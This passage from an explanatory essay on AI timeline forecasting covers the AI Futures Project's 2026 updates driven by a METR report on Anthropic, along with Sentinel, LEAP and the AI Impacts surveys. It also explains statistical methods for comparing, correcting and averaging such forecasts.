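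Kokotajlo and colleagues also forecast when *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) will arrive. TED-AI, their closest equivalent to strong AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That spring, the median dates for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some confidence in the time horizon method, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. The update added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies.

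The uplift method assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The method therefore gives a date of May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic found an average of 4, but staff may well overestimate how much faster they work. Using 4 in the formula moves the date to September 2027, while using 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

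The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. It is weak support, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and knew roughly what dates they expected. Their overall forecasts still differed a lot, especially in the later years:

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
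| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All of these assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. All six authors now thought a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The range presumably reflects differences between the authors.

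Their biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic from five days earlier. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data. It tracked a combined score on many tests, which had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

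METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed how uncertain this was. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, the guess implies that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. If AI's share were half, the speedup would be 1.45 times. METR also concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report leaves out the specific evidence for this.

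The authors tried several ways of turning the acceleration into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point gained on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
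| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the team's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these dates depend on information about a single company, so they would probably all be wrong together if Anthropic's figures were misleading.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. The date therefore relies on the fewer than 4% of runs that match METR's estimate. Using those runs is reasonable if the model was right and something unlikely happened, but if the model was wrong, they may get the right speed for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error and reached no firm conclusion. They also said they had published quickly and might have made mistakes, though they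 doubted any would change the overall result.

The change was especially large for Lifland. His August forecast gave the Automated Coder roughly a 20% chance by the end of 2027, and a Superhuman AI Researcher should be harder to build. Going from 20% to 50% requires evidence that is four times as likely if the early date is right as if it is wrong. METR's report might be evidence that strong, but much of its strength depends on the 80% guess and on evidence the public can't see.

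### Sentinel and other forecasters

Sentinel, a team that publishes a weekly brief on global risks, made a similar change. Its forecasters had estimated when an AI system would far outperform the best human at every cognitive task, a higher standard than TED-AI. Sentinel reported that their individual medians ranged from 2028 to 2050, with 2031 in the middle. (The brief first gave a different year by mistake.) At least one forecaster's 90% range extended to "never".

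In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel's forecast date had moved to about 2028. The group's middle forecast is now about where its most aggressive member's used to be. Croxton's report came two weeks after METR's, so the shift may be another response to the same evidence rather than a separate reason to expect strong AI soon.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less convinced by the AI Futures Project's dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He agreed with the direction of the updates but worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that many of them should have updated months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going.

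### How much weight the small teams deserve

The best argument for listening to the AI Futures Project is that its members work on this question continually. A typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey spent 16 minutes on the whole survey, and most respondents had not thought much about when HLMI would arrive. The project also shows its inputs, so a reader who thinks the uplift is 1.2 instead of 2 can work out a different date.

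Self-selection is a bigger problem for the team than for any survey, because people who think strong AI is a century away rarely take a job forecasting its arrival. Lifland and colleagues also argue for an industry-wide pause in frontier development. Their forecasts may well be why, but someone who has publicly called for a pause could find it harder to revise their forecasts to later dates.

The forecasters have moved their dates later in the past, which is somewhat reassuring. A forecaster who only ever moved in one direction would be easier to dismiss, because anyone who can predict their next revision should make it now. *AI 2027* appeared after one such change. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, the project's history of its forecasts, puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, and at 2028 a month later. In January 2026 the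 middle 80% of his forecast for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

Frequent revision makes the team's accuracy harder to judge. If strong AI arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo could point to his median from February 2025, and a critic could point to a different one. The fair method is to score every forecast for the period it was in force, as some forecasting tournaments do. The record of *AI 2027* will not settle the question either. In August the team estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had described, which is impressive given how aggressive it was, but the team was grading its own work.

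Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because people who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, which seems plausible for six colleagues using one model, six people are worth 1.2. Large panels suffer from this too. At a correlation of 0.2, 300 experts are worth about five. LEAP's advantage over a small team is therefore real but much smaller than the numbers of people suggest, and it depends mainly on how differently its members think.

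LEAP's AGI forecasts also predate METR's report, so six months of news may explain part of the gap between the panel and the team. It can't explain most of the gap, since Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was already mid-2028 when the panel gave AGI a 20% chance by 2039. Todd found that experts had recently underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not necessarily all the way to 2027.

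The end of 2027 is close enough to test the team's forecasts in principle, but outsiders may find it difficult to recognize a Superhuman AI Researcher. The definition depends on whether a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI, a choice that no company is likely to face. A company that would choose the AI might still keep its staff and have good commercial reasons not to tell anyone. TED-AI should be easier to recognize because outsiders could test whether it beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, provided that its developer lets them use it.

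## How to compare answers to different questions

In 2023, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047. In spring 2026, the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave 2050 as their median year for AGI. The two groups seem to agree, but they were forecasting different events, and the panel's date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Anyone comparing two forecasts like these should ask six questions:

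1. What has to happen, and who decides whether it has?
2. When did people answer?
3. What did the question tell them to assume?
4. Is the answer a probability, a median year, a most likely year or something else?
5. Who answered?
6. How did the organizers combine the answers?

It then helps to pick one calendar year and work out each forecast's probability for it. For this pair, 2039 is convenient because the panel's results include a figure for that year.

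### Which event is harder

Event A is harder than event B if any system that achieved A would also achieve B. In that case,

$$P(A \text{ by year } t) \le P(B \text{ by year } t)$$

for every year. If one group gives the harder event a *higher* probability than another group gives the easier one, the difference in definitions can't be the reason.

HLMI looks harder than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical work and has a stricter cost limit. But LEAP's AGI is harder in some respects. It has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, while HLMI has to outperform "human workers", who might be average ones. LEAP also requires a commercial product and the agreement of more than half the panel. Even so, HLMI should be less likely than AGI by 2039.

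For some pairs of events, neither has to come first. An AI could take over AI research without being able to learn Montezuma's Revenge, or the reverse, so the probability of one doesn't limit the probability of the other.

### Removing the "if"

The 20% chance of AGI by 2039 calculated earlier for LEAP's experts is the product of two medians reported by the Forecasting Research Institute:

$$P(\text{by 2039}) = P(\text{by 2100}) \times P(\text{by 2039} \mid \text{by 2100}) = 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

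This is exact for one person's answers, but the two medians may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panelist | By 2100 | By 2039, if by 2100 | By 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Third | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12% |

Multiplying the medians gives 20%, but the median panelist's probability is 12%. If the same answers were paired differently, the median could be as low as 8% or as high as 22.5%. To get the right figure, the organizers have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

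Other conditions are harder to remove because nobody gave a probability for them. The HLMI question assumes no major disruption to science, and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. To use such a forecast as a plain prediction, a reader has to supply the missing numbers:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

Here *C* is the condition. Lifland and colleagues gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If a reader thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance, and that TED-AI would have only a 5% chance during one, the range becomes 29% to 53%.

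### Allowing for the years that have passed

An old forecast includes probability for years that are now over. If *F(t)* is the original probability of arrival by year *t*, and the event has not happened by year *s*, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{by } t \mid \text{not by } s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}$$

For the 2016 survey, this lowered the chance of HLMI by 2061 from 50% to 44%.

The 2023 survey needs the same correction. Its published forecast gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the annual chance is constant until 2027, and constant at a different level from 2027 to 2047, the forecast implies about 8% by the end of 2026, 18% by 2030 and 37% by 2039. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the 2030 and 2039 figures fall to about 11% and 32%. Quoting the survey today as giving 18% by 2030 therefore overstates the chance by more than half.

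The formula uses only the fact that the event hasn't happened, so it can only lower the probability of arrival by a given date. It leaves out everything else people have learned, such as the speed of recent progress, which can easily matter more. For example, in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that their timelines "haven't changed much". An elapsed-time correction would have moved those dates slightly later, but in November the team moved them much earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic.

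Correcting an average of many people's forecasts also differs from asking the same people again. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance by 2025 and 90% by 2030, and another gives it 0% and 10%. Their average is 40% by 2025 and 50% by 2030. If 2025 passes without the event, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 17\%$$

by 2030. But if each forecaster corrects her own curve, the first now says 50% and the second 10%, which average 30%. The formula gives the first forecaster less weight because she expected the event by 2025 and was wrong, while a new survey counts her answer as much as anyone else's. This may be one reason why the surveys' 10% dates have stayed only a few years away.

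### What kind of number it is

A date can be a median, an average or the single most likely year, and for lopsided forecasts these can be far apart. The invented respondent whose gamma curve appeared near the beginning had a median of about 15 years, but her most likely arrival time was only about eight years away. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a later note to *AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. Treating 2027 as their median would make their forecast look earlier than it was.

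Agreeing with a statement also differs from giving a probability. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but Hadshar reports that only about 26% gave it a probability of 50% or more by 2070, two years before that deadline. Among the experts, about 61% agreed and 36% gave such a probability. Some people may have agreed because they thought AGI was a serious possibility, even if not a likely one. An expected share of votes isn't a probability either, although *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, originally presented it as one.

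### Averages and medians

The HLMI dates are often quoted as the median expert's answers, but they come from the average of everyone's curves. LEAP reports medians. Nobody can convert one into the other without the individual answers, which AI Impacts has published for the 2023 survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out the answers from people who gave probabilities:

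| Chance within | HLMI, average | HLMI, median | FAOL, average | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 12.3% | 2% |
| 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 54.6% | 50% | 24.7% | 10% |

The difference between the average and the median matters most for the near term. The average for HLMI within ten years is nearly twice the median, because a minority gave high figures. About 15% of respondents answered 50% or more, and at least 15% answered zero. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the average is 6% even though at least half the respondents answered zero. According to Adamczewski, the median curve starts below the average curve for every milestone he checked and eventually overtakes it.

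The choice of curve matters little to the combined forecast. Some of the gamma curves fit badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three of each person's answers, the combined forecast hardly changed.

For comparison with the panel, the researchers' average forecast gives about a 32% chance of HLMI by 2039, after allowing for elapsed time. With medians instead of the average, the result depends on how the question was asked. Respondents who named years gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance, which works out to about 38% by 2039 using the same interpolation. The medians from respondents who gave probabilities imply about 20%.

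LEAP's experts gave the easier event a 20% chance by the same year, so the researchers seem to have been more optimistic, even though the headline dates were only three years apart. It is unclear how much more optimistic they were, because the gap disappears under one of the two question formats. The panel's voting rule could also explain some of the gap. If the panel took three years to recognize AGI, the right year for HLMI would be 2036, and the researchers' average for that year is about 25%. But even equal figures would be a little surprising, because HLMI ought to be less likely.

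### The near-term forecasts side by side

The table gives the near-term figures from the surveys, the 2022 tournament, LEAP and the AI Futures Project. It also includes a forecast by Samotsvety, a small team of successful tournament forecasters, which Hadshar lists for comparison.

| Forecasters | Event | Asked | Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than people | mid-2016 | No major disruption to science | 10% by 2025 |
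| AI researchers | HLMI | October 2023 | No major disruption to science | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2031 |
| AI researchers | FAOL: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | October 2023 | None | 10% by 2037 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI: at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP experts | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals at most non-physical work, by majority vote | April–May 2026 | None, after removing the "if" | About 20% by 2039 |
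| Tournament superforecasters | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | October 2022 | None | 1% by 2030 |
| Tournament AI specialists | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | October 2022 | None | 9% by 2030 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Advanced AI: one system passes four tests | October 2022 | None | 5% by 2035 |
| Tournament AI specialists | Advanced AI | October 2022 | None | 5% by 2029 |
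| Samotsvety | AI passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts | January 2023 | None | 31% by 2030 |

The researchers' figures are averages of curves, while the tournament and LEAP figures are medians. The 5% figures are the early ends of the forecasters' 90% ranges. None of the figures is adjusted for elapsed time.

### Definitions or disagreement

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a definition is to compare one group's answers to two questions asked at the same time. The tournament's superforecasters put the median date of advanced AI at 2060. Linear interpolation between their probabilities for 2050 and 2100 gives Bostrom's affirmation a 50% chance by about 2077. Largely the same people answered both questions, so most of the 17-year gap must come from differences between the events or from how people read the questions.

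To measure disagreement, one can compare different people's answers to the same question. For example, superforecasters put the probability of Bostrom's affirmation by 2030 at 1% and specialists put it at 9%, although only five specialists answered.

Most comparisons mix differences between the questions with differences of opinion, but ranking the questions by difficulty can help separate them. The tournament's definition of advanced AI falls between Metaculus's weak and strict versions of AGI in difficulty. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus community's dates for those versions were 2028 and 2040. If the tournament's forecasters had agreed with that community, their date for advanced AI would have fallen between those years. The superforecasters said 2060 and the experts 2046, so both groups expected slower progress than the Metaculus community did.

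The same reasoning applies to the widest gap in the table. TED-AI is at least roughly as hard as LEAP's AGI because it has to match top experts rather than the 90th percentile, although its definition sets no limit on cost. TED-AI should therefore be less likely by any given date. Yet the AI Futures Project gave it at least 35% before 2028, while LEAP's experts gave AGI about 20% by 2039. Using the invented numbers above to remove the slowdown assumption still leaves the TED-AI estimate at 29% or more. The remaining gap reflects both real disagreement and six months of news.

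Samotsvety's forecast is harder to compare, because a Turing test against a well-advised human is neither clearly harder nor clearly easier than convincing Bostrom. Samotsvety gave its version of AGI 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, while the superforecasters gave Bostrom's affirmation 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for the same years. The forecasts are close for 2100 but far apart for 2030. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts, which may explain some of the difference.

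### Combining many forecasts

Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel. For the Brier score, this is exact:

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The left side is the score of the average forecast. The right side contains the average of everyone's scores and the spread of their forecasts. Since the spread can't be negative, the average forecast never does worse than the individual forecasts do on average.

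The average forecast can still score much worse than most of the individual forecasts. In the earlier example of ten researchers, one gives HLMI a 99% chance within three years and nine give it 0.1%. If HLMI doesn't arrive, the average forecast scores 0.010, which is much better than the researchers' average score of 0.098 but much worse than the 0.000001 that nine of them score.

Differences between small probabilities also have little effect on the average. Adamczewski compares it with the *geometric mean of odds*, which converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric method gives odds equivalent to 3.2%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the average falls to 5.05% and the geometric result to 1.0%. This greater sensitivity is an advantage if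 the forecaster has good reasons for saying 0.1% rather than 1%, but if she is just overconfident, it can make the combined forecast too low.

The geometric method fails on the AI Impacts surveys because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined probability 0%, or undefined if someone else answered 100%. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the cutoff. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average roughly matches the geometric method if answers below 10% are raised to 10% and answers above 90% are lowered to 90%. This is a large change to a forecast about the next few years, where many answers are below 10%.

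Adamczewski chose the median instead, mainly for convenience, because the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same curve. He rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low". He also gave the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight because they are two framings of one question. The combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103, compared with 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the published HLMI curve. Choices made after the survey closed can therefore move the 20% date by 17 years. Showing the two questions separately avoids choosing how to combine them, but lets readers pick the result they like. Adamczewski found that, of seven papers that cited either date, six gave only the HLMI date.

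Any method of averaging gives the same result whether or not the forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each moves to 80% after learning something. If they learned the same thing, the right combined answer is 80%. If they learned independent things, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, and the right answer is 94%. An average gives 80% in both cases. AI forecasters mostly read the same news and benchmark results, so there is little reason to push their average further towards 0% or 100%.

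### Expertise and forecasting skill

Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as the researchers know, have no unusual skill at forecasting. They cite research by Philip Tetlock and others in which subject experts forecast poorly, and point out that when answers differ this widely, few of them can be close to the truth. They also cite James Surowiecki's argument that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works best when the errors are unrelated, but the large effects of question wording show that respondents share at least some errors.

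Superforecasters, by contrast, have demonstrated forecasting skill, but mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with answers due soon. Hadshar notes little evidence that this skill carries over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Questions about strong AI involve all three. Forecasters with good records can also disagree, as the gap between Samotsvety's estimates and those of the tournament's superforecasters shows.

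The best evidence on which group to trust about AI comes from recent AI questions. Todd found that experts had underestimated progress less than superforecasters had. This is a reason to give experts somewhat more weight on questions about the next few years, but a weaker one for later dates, because the questions covered only 18 months of unusually fast progress. It also matters which experts answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* roughly describes the 2025 benchmark forecasters as junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040. Their good results are little evidence that economists on LEAP, or senior researchers who have never tried to forecast a benchmark, are accurate.
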